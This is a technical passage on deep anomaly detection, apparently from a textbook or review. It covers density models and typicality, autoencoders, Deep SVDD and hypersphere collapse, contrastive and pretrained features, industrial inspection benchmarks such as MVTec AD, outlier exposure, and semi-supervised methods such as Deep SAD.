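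Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a one-class SVM on the raw pixels of cat photographs and tested whether it flagged dogs, then did the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.517, barely better than chance, even though they chose the kernel width and ν that gave the best test result. A neural network trained on the same photographs reached 0.888.

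The features therefore matter more than the shape of the boundary. A network can estimate the density of normal inputs, reconstruct them, map them close to a common centre, or supply features for a simpler detector, and each approach fails in a different way.

### Density models

The most direct approach is to train a network to estimate the density of normal inputs and flag any input whose estimated density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a network that converts images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps and so gives an exact density for each image. The paper reports density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

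| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.83 |

In both cases, the model gave novel images a higher density than normal ones. The gap of 1.07 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A detector that flagged low densities would rate the house numbers as more normal than the animals and vehicles it had trained on. Two other density models, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

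Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in Glow's formula for log-density, which adds the log-density of the noise to a term for how much the network stretches space around the image. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as it should be, but the stretching term outweighed that difference. The stretching term can't be the only cause, though, because they found the same problem in a version of Glow trained to stretch space by the same amount everywhere.

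For this simpler version, they trace the gap to the variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model. A one-dimensional Gaussian shows why variance matters. If normal data have mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density of x is a constant minus x²/2. Over test data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log-density is the same constant minus v/2. Test data with a variance of 0.25 therefore get a higher average log-density than the normal data. House-number images have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they fall nearer the peak of the model's density.

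### Typical inputs are not the most probable ones

The effect is much stronger in many dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance itself is therefore close to 32, and about 99.5% of samples lie between 30 and 34 from the centre.

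The density, however, is highest at the centre. It is proportional to exp(−r²/2) at distance r, so it is e⁵¹² times, or more than 10²²² times, as high at the centre as at distance 32. Samples almost never land near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows in proportion to r¹⁰²³, so the probability of landing in the shell is proportional to r¹⁰²³ exp(−r²/2), which peaks just below r = 32.

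A detector that flags only low-density inputs would rate the centre as the most normal input, even though normal data practically never occur there. Testing for typicality fixes this by flagging inputs with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. In the Gaussian example, a detector that accepted only inputs at distances between 30 and 34 from the centre would flag the centre itself.

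Typicality is still a weak test. The point (32, 0, 0, …, 0) lies 32 standard deviations out in its first coordinate, which would never happen by chance, but the detector accepts it because its distance from the centre is typical. Reducing a thousand coordinates to a single density discards the information needed to reject it. A two-sided test also needs a clear gap between the densities of normal and novel inputs. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on ImageNet, it gave CIFAR-10 images only modestly higher densities than ImageNet images, so such a test would probably separate the two poorly.

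### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. It works like the reconstruction method used on wind turbines, but can also use nonlinear combinations of the variables. The novelty score is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and its reconstruction x̂.

Suppose that in the normal data, two temperatures are always equal and range from 0 to 1. An autoencoder with a single number in its middle layer can store their average and rebuild both temperatures from it. It turns a reading of (0.2, 0.8) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.18, so the detector flags the reading. But it rebuilds (50, 50) exactly, so the detector misses that anomaly. The network has learned that the temperatures are equal but not their range. In general, an autoencoder can rebuild an anomaly that follows the same regularities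 as the normal data.

The width of the middle layer controls this behaviour but is hard to choose. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. Without any compression, the network can copy every input perfectly, including anomalies. If it compresses everything to a constant, the best it can do is return the average of the training data. The right width lies between these extremes, but normal data give little guidance on where, because the network generally reconstructs normal inputs better as the layer widens.

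Hayashi and colleagues are pessimistic about autoencoders for this reason. They say the networks generalise too well, and note that many variants have brought little improvement. They also point out that features useful for reconstruction are not necessarily useful for telling classes apart. An autoencoder for photographs of dogs may use much of its middle layer to encode the colour of the grass, because grass fills so many pixels.

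A more recent remedy restricts what the middle layer can represent. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) build this layer from learned boxes, each of which specifies a range for every variable. The layer encodes how strongly an input belongs to each box relative to the others. Inputs far outside all the boxes, on the same side in every relevant variable, get nearly the same code wherever they lie. The network then reconstructs them as something close to the average normal input, so the error grows with distance. If only a few variables are abnormal, the boxes whose ranges they fall outside get less weight, but the paper offers no comparable guarantee about the error.

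This would catch the reading of (50, 50) if Diop and Plantevit did not clip every test value to the range seen in training. Clipping turns (50, 50) into (1, 1), an ordinary reading. They think clipping is unlikely to hide anomalies and observed no case where it did, but it would be sensible to add a separate check for out-of-range values. Across 48 data sets, their method had the best average rank for AUROC among 23 detectors, though it was not significantly different from six others. Most of the other detectors had trained on data that contained anomalies, which makes the overall ranking hard to interpret.

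### Deep SVDD

Ruff and colleagues objected that autoencoders are trained to compress data instead of to detect anomalies. Their alternative, Deep SVDD, adapts the smallest-ball method, SVDD, by letting a neural network learn the features as well. Let φ(x; W) be the features that a network with weights W computes for input x, and let c be a fixed centre. Deep SVDD solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

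The first term pulls the features of normal inputs towards the centre. The second, summed over the network's layers, is a standard penalty on large weights. The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². If the network can map varied images of dogs to nearly the same point only by learning what dogs have in common, other images should land further away.

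There is an easier way to minimise the objective, which is to ignore the input. Take a network with a single layer, φ(x) = Wx + b. Setting W to zero and b to c sends every input exactly to the centre, and both terms of the objective fall to zero, the lowest possible value. The detector is then useless, because novel inputs go to the centre too. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and derive three design rules to prevent it:

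- Fix the centre before training, and don't put it where a network with all-zero weights would send its inputs. If the network could move the centre, it could set all its weights to zero and move the centre to match. Ruff and colleagues use the average output of the untrained or pretrained network on some training data.
- Leave out bias terms such as b, which allow a layer to produce a constant regardless of its input.
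- Avoid activation functions with a non-zero bound. A sigmoid unit, for example, can be pushed so close to its upper limit of 1 on every training input that it acts as a constant and takes the place of a bias. ReLU units are safe in this respect because their only bound is zero.

These rules remove the obvious shortcuts, but some remain. Suppose one pixel is white in every normal image. The network can map every training image to the centre by using only that pixel, with suitable weights. A novel image with the same white pixel would then map to the centre too. More generally, the objective favours only features that normal inputs share, whether or not those features distinguish them from novel inputs.

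*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that one of these rules, leaving out bias terms, may make the network learn worse features. One of its remedies keeps the bias terms and at the same time trains the network to sort the training images into randomly assigned classes, which a network that outputs a constant cannot do. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of Deep SVDD. It also lists the use of rules of thumb, instead of the optimisation, to set the centre and radius.

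A ball can also be the wrong shape even when the features do not collapse. Pulling data towards a centre does not spread them evenly around it. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that the ball may therefore contain large regions without any normal data. The detector accepts novel inputs that fall in those regions.

### Scoring features by distance

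The features and the boundary can also be learned in separate steps. A designer can first train a network on a task constructed from the normal data, or take one pretrained on a large dataset. The designer then computes the features z = φ(x) of the normal examples and scores each new input by the distance between its features and theirs. Two distances are in common use.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the normal features, relative to how much those features usually vary. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, the score is

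s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first scores about 4 and the second scores 80, because the features normally rise and fall together and only the second point breaks that pattern.

The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from an input to the k normal examples closest to it:

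s(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖, summed over the k nearest.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the normal features form a single ellipsoid, so, like a single Gaussian, it fails when they form two separate clusters. It also needs plenty of data. A network may produce 768 features, and with fewer than 768 examples the covariance matrix has no inverse without modification. A nearest-neighbour detector can follow clusters of any shape, but it has to store its examples, and a single defective item among them makes similar items look normal.

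Neither distance can capture a difference that the features do not represent. This is why the network described earlier, which learned airplanes, cats and trucks, failed to detect dogs. Most of the progress since 2018 has come from better features.

### One class of CIFAR-10 as normal

The standard test of progress uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Researchers treat one class as normal, train on its 5,000 training images, then test on 1,000 new images of that class and 9,000 images of the other nine. They repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the ten AUROCs.

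In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, Deep SVDD brought no overall gain over kernel methods on photographs. It averaged 0.648, the same as kernel SVDD, which had the help of a few labelled test images to choose its kernel width. An ordinary kernel density estimate averaged 0.649 without such help, and an autoencoder averaged 0.594. Ruff and colleagues noticed that density estimation did best on classes with a strong overall layout or colour. Most truck pictures, for instance, have street below and sky above, which a method can detect without recognising the truck. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD did improve on kernel SVDD, averaging 0.948 against 0.913.

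Golan and El-Yaniv reached 0.860 in the same year by giving the network a harder task. They applied 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations to every normal image and trained an ordinary classifier to predict which combination had been applied. No one had to label the images by hand, because the computer had made the changes itself. The network cannot solve this task with a constant output. It has to learn something about a horse's legs and back, for example, to detect that a picture of one is upside down.

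A simple version of their score applies each transformation to a new image and averages the classifier's probabilities for the correct transformations. If the classifier cannot identify how the image was rotated, the image is probably novel. The full version, which compares the classifier's outputs with their distribution on normal images, performed slightly better.

The method fails when the transformation leaves the normal data unchanged. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to tell handwritten 8s from their mirror images, which look much the same, and it learned little that would help it detect a 3. The AUROC was 0.646. The same task gave 0.957 with 3 as normal and 8 as novel, and using sideways shifts instead of mirroring gave 0.919 with 8 as normal. The method also performed poorly when the normal class was varied. On a larger version of the benchmark, it reached only 0.580 when the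 normal class was invertebrates other than insects.

*CSI*, by Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), combined such transformations with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. The computer makes two copies of each image by random cropping, recolouring and the like. For an image with features z and a copy with features z⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ],

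where sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, τ is a constant and the sum covers the copy and all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the two copies move together and the other images move away. It therefore pushes normal images apart from each other, the opposite of what Deep SVDD does, and this forces the network to represent the differences between them.

Tack and colleagues' method, CSI, treats a rotated image as different from the original and trains the network to push their features apart, whereas ordinary contrastive learning either avoids rotations or treats the rotated image as another copy. CSI also trains the network to identify the rotation. The basic score is the cosine similarity between the features of a new image and those of the nearest training image, multiplied by the length of the new image's feature vector, which tends to be greater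 for normal images. CSI combines these scores over all the rotations and adds the rotation classifier's output. Its average AUROC was 0.943.

In effect, CSI uses rotated normal images as stand-ins for the novel inputs it will receive. This is another assumption about Q. It is reasonable for photographs of horses but bad for aerial photographs, where a rotated image is usually as normal as the original.

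PANDA (2021) took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, adjusted it briefly to draw the normal class together, and scored new images by their nearest neighbours. It reached 0.962 in the ranking that Hayashi and colleagues compiled in April 2024.

| Method | Source of the features | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM on raw pixels | none | 0.620 |
| Deep SVDD (2018) | pulling normal images towards a centre | 0.648 |
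| Geometric transformations (2018) | recognising 72 transformations of normal images | 0.860 |
| CSI (2020) | contrasting normal images with each other and with rotated copies | 0.943 |
| PANDA (2021) | classifying ImageNet, then adjusting to normal images | 0.962 |

The largest gain came from replacing an objective that a network could satisfy by giving every input the same output with a task that required it to tell inputs apart. Bigger networks may explain part of this gain, since Ruff and colleagues used a small, older design. But when Tack and colleagues reran three earlier transformation methods on their own network, one improved from 0.833 to 0.884 and the other two got slightly worse. The best of the three reached 0.898, so most of CSI's additional gain probably came from contrastive learning.

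The most recent gains came from outside data. By 2024 a model trained to match images with captions had reached 0.985 on this test without any training on the normal class, and 0.996 with outlier exposure, which adds images from other sources as examples of what is not normal. With scores this high, the test is no longer of much use for comparing methods. It was also easy in one respect, because most of its classes are as different from each other as frogs and ships. CSI's scores for individual classes ranged from 0.991 for cars down to 0.864 for cats, where the nine other classes include dogs.

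Pretrained features can also get worse with further training. Hayashi and colleagues note that two methods in the ranking scored only 0.837 and 0.865 despite starting from pretrained networks. They suggest that these networks lost information about other classes by overfitting to one. That would be a milder form of the collapse that Deep SVDD has to avoid, and it may be why successful methods adjust only a few layers or stop after a few passes through the data.

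### Industrial inspection

A factory that wants to find scratched or broken products has many pictures of good ones and few of each possible defect. MVTec AD, published in 2019, became the standard benchmark for this problem. It has 15 categories of objects and textures, with 3,629 normal images for training and 1,725 images for testing.

Defects are often small, so most detectors examine an image piece by piece. PatchCore (2022) uses a pretrained network to compute features for each patch of the normal images, and stores a varied selection of these features in a memory bank. It scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the nearest neighbour in the bank, and scores the whole image by its most unusual patches. CodeSOTA's leaderboard *Visual anomaly detection, the industrial gold standard* (2026) lists PatchCore's AUROC for whole images as 0.991.

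INP-Former reaches 0.997 with a single model for all 15 categories. It rebuilds the pretrained features of an image instead of its pixels. From each test image it extracts a few prototypes, which should capture the normal patterns in that image, and it rebuilds every patch from these. It should rebuild a scratch poorly because the scratch occupies too little of the image to affect the prototypes. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) confirmed the result in *Reproducing INP-Former*. When they let the network use all the features of the image instead of the prototypes, the average fell to 0.982. The prototypes therefore help prevent the network from copying defects, though it did very well without them.

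Most of these detectors' ability comes from pretraining. *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) describes a detector that does no training of its own and compares new images with a few normal ones. It scored 0.964 with one normal image per category and 0.989 with sixteen. A network can learn little about glass from one picture of a good bottle, so nearly all of its ability to tell a crack from a reflection must come from pretraining.

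However, *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022), a survey, criticises MVTec AD for its overly consistent lighting, the careful alignment of objects in some categories and the small number of functional defects. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the data set's plain backgrounds with random textures while keeping the objects and defects the same. This lowered the performance of popular methods by between 1.7 and 16 percentage points and sometimes changed their ranking.

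MVTec AD 2, released in 2025, was designed to be harder. Its eight categories include transparent vials, reflective cans and heaps of overlapping walnuts, and some test images have lighting that does not occur in training. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former on it with the default settings, and its AUROC for whole images was 0.634 on the public test set, compared with 0.997 on the older benchmark. Using one prototype instead of the default six raised the AUROC to 0.658.

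The benchmark's official challenge asks detectors to mark the defective pixels and ranks them by F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall, here counted in pixels. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, give these results on the two hidden test sets:

| Method | F1, lighting as in training | F1, familiar and new lighting mixed |
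|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the best of the 2025 entries compared | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

These percentages are not comparable with the AUROCs above. F1 depends on a threshold and on the exact outline of each defect, so a detector could rank images fairly well and still score badly. ISVL was largely based on INP-Former, which suggests that the reproduction scored low on whole images partly because of the default settings, and not only because of the method.

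Like PatchCore, SuperADD stores the features of normal patches and measures the distance to the nearest one. Its network is DINOv3, a model with about 840 million parameters, whose weights stay unchanged. SuperADD also varies the brightness of the training images, processes each picture in overlapping sections and closes small gaps in the regions it marks. SuperADD made all these changes at once, so the improvement over PatchCore cannot be credited to the newer features alone. *MATCH* (2026) tested a much smaller version of DINOv3 with another kind of detector and found that an older network did as well or better.

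SuperADD's scores also vary widely around its average. It scored 88% on fabric but 12% on cans in familiar lighting, and 0.4% on cans when the lighting was mixed. Roming and colleagues report that it often misses thin scratches and missing parts, such as a broken-off piece of a wall plug or an empty vial. It probably overlooks missing parts because it judges patches by what they contain. Where a piece has broken off, the patch shows plain background, and the memory bank contains many background patches.

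### Whether pretrained detectors are still one-class

Hayashi and colleagues argue that a detector with pretrained features has not learned from only one class. The top nine methods in their CIFAR-10 ranking all used a pretrained model, so they would remove these methods from the comparison and put CSI first. They would allow pretraining on purely artificial images, which belong to no real class. But they accept that the objection does not matter to anyone who only wants to detect anomalies.

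Only the last stage of PatchCore trains on normal data alone, but this surely doesn't matter to a factory, which has to supply data only for that stage. PatchCore needs no pictures of defects from the production line, and the difficulty of collecting those was the reason to use a one-class method.

The objection is much stronger when we want to know how well a detector handles unforeseen inputs. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, trucks and airliners. A detector built on ImageNet features that treats cats as normal and flags dogs is using a distinction its network learned from labelled examples of both. Its score shows that it can separate categories the network already represents, but is weaker evidence that it can detect a category absent from pretraining. Training without labels does not resolve this, because DINO networks, which are trained that way, still learn from images of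 many kinds of object.

The industrial results are somewhat better evidence, because ImageNet has no categories for cracked bottles or frayed cables. Features learned from everyday photographs evidently represent texture and shape well enough to reveal many defects they were not trained to detect, though not all, as the results on cans show. It is also becoming harder to check whether a defect is new to the network. DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images, and a researcher testing it on something unfamiliar would first have to establish that none of those images shows it.

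## Adding examples of what is not normal

Pretraining indirectly gives a detector information about things outside the normal class. A designer can also provide it directly by training the detector on examples of what is not normal. These can be random points, unrelated real data or actual anomalies.

### Artificial outliers

Random points require no knowledge of anomalies. They stand in for the uniform second class that many one-class methods implicitly assume. Tax and Duin used them to choose the kernel width and ν for SVDD, the smallest-ball method:

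1. Fit the smallest ball around the normal data without a kernel.
2. Draw many artificial outliers uniformly from this ball.
3. Train an SVDD with a trial kernel width and a trial ν.
4. Compute λ × (share of training points that are support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the settings with the lowest result.

The first term in step 4 estimates the false alarm rate, and the second measures how much of the ball the acceptance region fills. Tax and Duin usually set λ to one half.

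They chose a ball because a box wastes nearly all of its points in the corners. For an even number of dimensions d, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills this share of it:

π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!)

The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 78.5% of it in 2 dimensions, but only 0.0000025%, or about one part in 40 million, in 20 dimensions. Suppose the normal data fill the ball and we draw 100,000 outliers from the cube. Almost certainly none of them lands in the ball, so the second term is zero whether the boundary encloses the whole ball or half of it, and nothing pushes the boundary inwards.

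Tax and Duin saw this effect when they trained a detector on 400 patches of one texture and tested it on patches of another. With 12 features per patch and 100,000 outliers drawn from a box, the detector accepted 50.7% of the other texture's patches. With outliers drawn from a ball, it accepted 15.6%, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 6.5%.

Drawing artificial outliers from a ball works for more features, but it eventually fails too. With 160 features, almost no artificial outliers fell inside the boundary, and the detector accepted 42% of the other texture. A small gap between the normal data and the ball's surface is enough to cause this. Shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth leaves 12% of its volume in 20 dimensions, but only five parts in 100 million in 160 dimensions.

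Uniform outliers are also a poor model of some novel inputs. In another pair of textures, the normal one showed straws and the novel one showed shorter pieces of straw. The shorter pieces fell within the normal data, and the detector accepted 98.9% of them as normal.

### Outlier exposure

Training on random noise also does little to help neural networks detect novel inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier to treat images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other novel images. They had far more success with outlier exposure, which uses a large collection of real but unrelated data as stand-ins for novel inputs.

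The main version starts from a classifier with K known classes, so its normal data carry class labels. Let f_k(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Training minimises

average of −log f_y(x) over normal inputs x of class y

+ λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log f_k(x′) over outliers x′.

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers. The detector flags inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, which works if training also lowers confidence on other kinds of novel input.

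| Normal data | AUROC without outliers | AUROC with outliers | FPR@95 without | FPR@95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Each figure is an average over several sets of novel images that Hendrycks and colleagues kept out of training. Using sentences from Wikipedia as outliers also improved text classifiers, raising the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.977 for newsgroup posts and from 0.616 to 0.893 for film reviews.

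Outlier exposure also partly corrects density models that score images of house numbers as more normal than the images of animals and vehicles they were trained on. It raised the AUROC of one such model, PixelCNN++, on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, though FPR@95 was still 87%.

The outlier collection takes the place of the reference distribution μ. Some collections work much better than others, and their variety matters most. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier improved as the number of outlier classes grew from 10 to 30, then levelled off. Artificial images from a generative network raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real outliers raised it to 0.972.

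The outliers need not closely resemble the novel inputs. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. But if the outliers differ from the normal data in a trivial way, such as text formatting, the network can satisfy the objective using that difference alone. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results on text after they processed the outliers to look more like the normal data.

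### Two-class classifiers with a few outliers

With outliers to train on, an ordinary two-class classifier can learn to tell them from normal data. The traditional objection is that it may leave the normal region open wherever the training data contained no outliers. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing an ordinary classifier with a method that closes the region.

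An ordinary classifier and hypersphere classification both turn an input into features z, then turn z into a probability that the input is normal. The ordinary classifier uses a weighted sum of the features, so it accepts inputs whose features lie in a half-space. Hypersphere classification uses exp(−‖z‖²), so it accepts inputs whose features lie in a ball around the origin. With the standard loss for classifiers, the loss is then ‖z‖² for a normal input and −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)) for an outlier. Without outliers, only the first term remains, and the method reduces to Deep SVDD.

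| Data | A method without outliers | Hypersphere classification | Two-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.943 (CSI) | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 0.916 (CSI) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| 200 kinds of bird | 0.590 (Deep SVDD) | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| 47 kinds of texture | 0.568 (Deep SVDD) | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec AD) | about 0.99 (PatchCore) | about 0.70 | 0.66 |

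In the first four rows, each test treats one class as normal and the rest as novel, and the figures are average AUROCs. The ordinary classifier did slightly better than hypersphere classification in all four.

It also needed few outliers. Ruff and colleagues found that 64 random images were enough to beat every earlier method on ImageNet. Liznerski and colleagues put the number at about 256, presumably because CSI had by then raised the best earlier AUROC from 0.857 to 0.916. The closed region helped only with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, or fewer than about 32 on ImageNet.

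With one outlier, hypersphere classification reached 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes. However, Liznerski and colleagues chose that outlier by searching for the image that gave the best test result, which requires access to the novel images. With the worst single image, the ordinary classifier scored 0.263, far below chance.

### How closely the outliers match the test

These results are less surprising given where the outliers came from. The ImageNet outliers came from a larger version of the same collection, without the 1,000 standard classes that supply the test images, but both sets contained photographs of everyday things. The CIFAR-10 outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection used to assemble CIFAR-10. Only the images that appear in the CIFAR data sets were removed, so the millions that remain almost certainly include other images of test classes such as cats and trucks,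 although Ruff and colleagues describe the outliers as free of those classes.

The outliers' close resemblance to the novel test images cannot be the whole explanation, because outliers from a single class that was absent from the test also worked fairly well. Ruff and colleagues suggest that one natural image contains many examples of unfamiliar content, from fine texture to overall layout. They blurred 64 outliers to remove the fine detail, and the AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but the AUROC could also have fallen because blurring lets the classifier separate outliers from normal images by sharpness alone, which is useless for detecting sharp novel images.

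The last row of the table is a better test of unforeseen inputs. Photographs of cats contain little information about how a screw can be damaged, and adding more of them barely changed the result. The ordinary classifier also needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes instead of one. The ordinary classifier is therefore a strong choice when the designer can collect outliers from roughly the same source as the novel inputs. Neither paper claims it is the best method in general.

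### Deep SAD

A factory may have photographs of a few actual defects, which are more relevant than any borrowed outliers. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to use them. Their method, Deep SAD, takes n unlabelled inputs xᵢ, which it assumes are mostly normal, and m labelled inputs x̃ⱼ, with ỹⱼ = +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous. It minimises

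(1/(n+m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ

plus the usual penalty on large weights. As in Deep SVDD, φ is the network and c a fixed centre, while η controls the influence of the labels.

For an anomaly, the exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its reciprocal. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 10, and one at 10 has a loss of 0.1, so training pushes known anomalies away from the centre. It does not push them towards each other, since anomalies need not have anything in common. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance, but training diverged because the network could lower the objective without limit.

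"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" tests Deep SAD on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal and labelled anomalies from just one of the other nine. The test set included all nine, so eight kinds of anomaly were new to the model.

| Labelled anomalies | AUROC, Deep SAD | Percentage points gained per 10 added labels | AUROC, two-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.609 | | |
| about 50 | 0.726 | 2.3 | 0.556 |
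| about 260 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 0.635 |
| about 560 | 0.798 | 0.06 | 0.677 |
| about 1,250 | 0.819 | 0.03 | 0.805 |

The first 50 labels helped more than the next 1,200 combined. Most of their benefit must have come from better detection of the unseen kinds of anomaly. The labelled kind makes up one ninth of the test anomalies, so even perfect detection of it would have accounted for only about 4 of the 12 points gained in AUROC.

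With few labels, the two-class classifier did much worse than Deep SAD, although it had succeeded with random outliers. This is probably because the labelled anomalies all showed one kind of thing, while a few dozen random photographs show many. Deep SAD reached 0.945 when Liznerski and colleagues trained it with varied web images, but they also used a different network.

Simpler images left less room for improvement. For pictures of clothing, 50 to 60 labels raised Deep SAD's AUROC only from 0.892 to 0.900. The method is still used, for example in *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026), a paper on electrical arcs between trains and overhead wires.

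### One defective example

Recent work has reduced the number of labels much further. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduced IDEAL in *Beyond Normal References*. It needs only a few normal images of a new product and one image of a defective unit, with the defect outlined.

IDEAL compares each patch of the defective image with the most similar normal patch and takes the difference between their features. It then removes most of the component along directions in which normal patches vary, such as lighting. A small network uses what remains to derive a set of directions that should be typical of defects in general. A patch of a new image gets a high score if it is far from every normal patch and its difference from them lies mostly along these directions.

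| Normal images | Defective images | AUROC on VisA | AUROC on MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.843 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.908 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.910 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.913 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.883 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.927 | 0.876 |

VisA and MPDD are collections of industrial images. As with Deep SAD, most of the gain came from the first label. Adding one defective image helped more than adding three normal ones on VisA, but less on MPDD. However, Wang and colleagues had already trained IDEAL on labelled images from MVTec AD, including many defective ones, so the table shows how much one more label helps with an unfamiliar product.

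### The cost of known anomalies

At a fixed false alarm rate, a detector that flags more normal inputs in one region must flag fewer elsewhere. Suppose normal inputs have two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. A one-class detector that flags inputs with x₁² + x₂² above 5.99 has a false alarm rate of 5%. It accepts an anomaly at (2.2, 0), where the sum is 4.84. If all the known anomalies lie near that point, training on them may produce a detector that uses only x₁ and flags inputs with x₁² above 3.84. This detector also has a false alarm rate of 5%, and it catches the known anomalies. But it accepts an anomaly at (0, 4), which the first detector would flag easily.

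Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect by comparing Deep SVDD with Deep SAD at the same target false alarm rate. They used labelled anomalies from one class and tested each of the other anomalous classes separately. On data about misuse of the radio spectrum, labels for one kind of misuse raised the detection rate for that kind and a similar one from almost zero to more than 93%, but lowered it by over 50% for two dissimilar kinds.

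The harm was greatest when the labelled anomalies resembled the normal data. When tops were the normal class of clothing, training on labelled shirts improved the detection of pullovers but lowered the detection rate for some dissimilar classes. Training on labelled sneakers raised the detection rates for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to at least 80% and did little harm elsewhere. Ye and colleagues think that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the score. This is a problem because a designer most needs labels for the anomalies that look almost normal. Training on both shirts and sneakers improved detection for most classes, but the rate for trousers still fell.

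Ordinary classifiers also do worse when the anomalies they train on lack variety. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal class consisted of red digits and the digit one in any colour. A two-class classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 when its training included varied outliers from another source, but only 0.75 when it included a limited subset of the real anomalies, such as blue digits.

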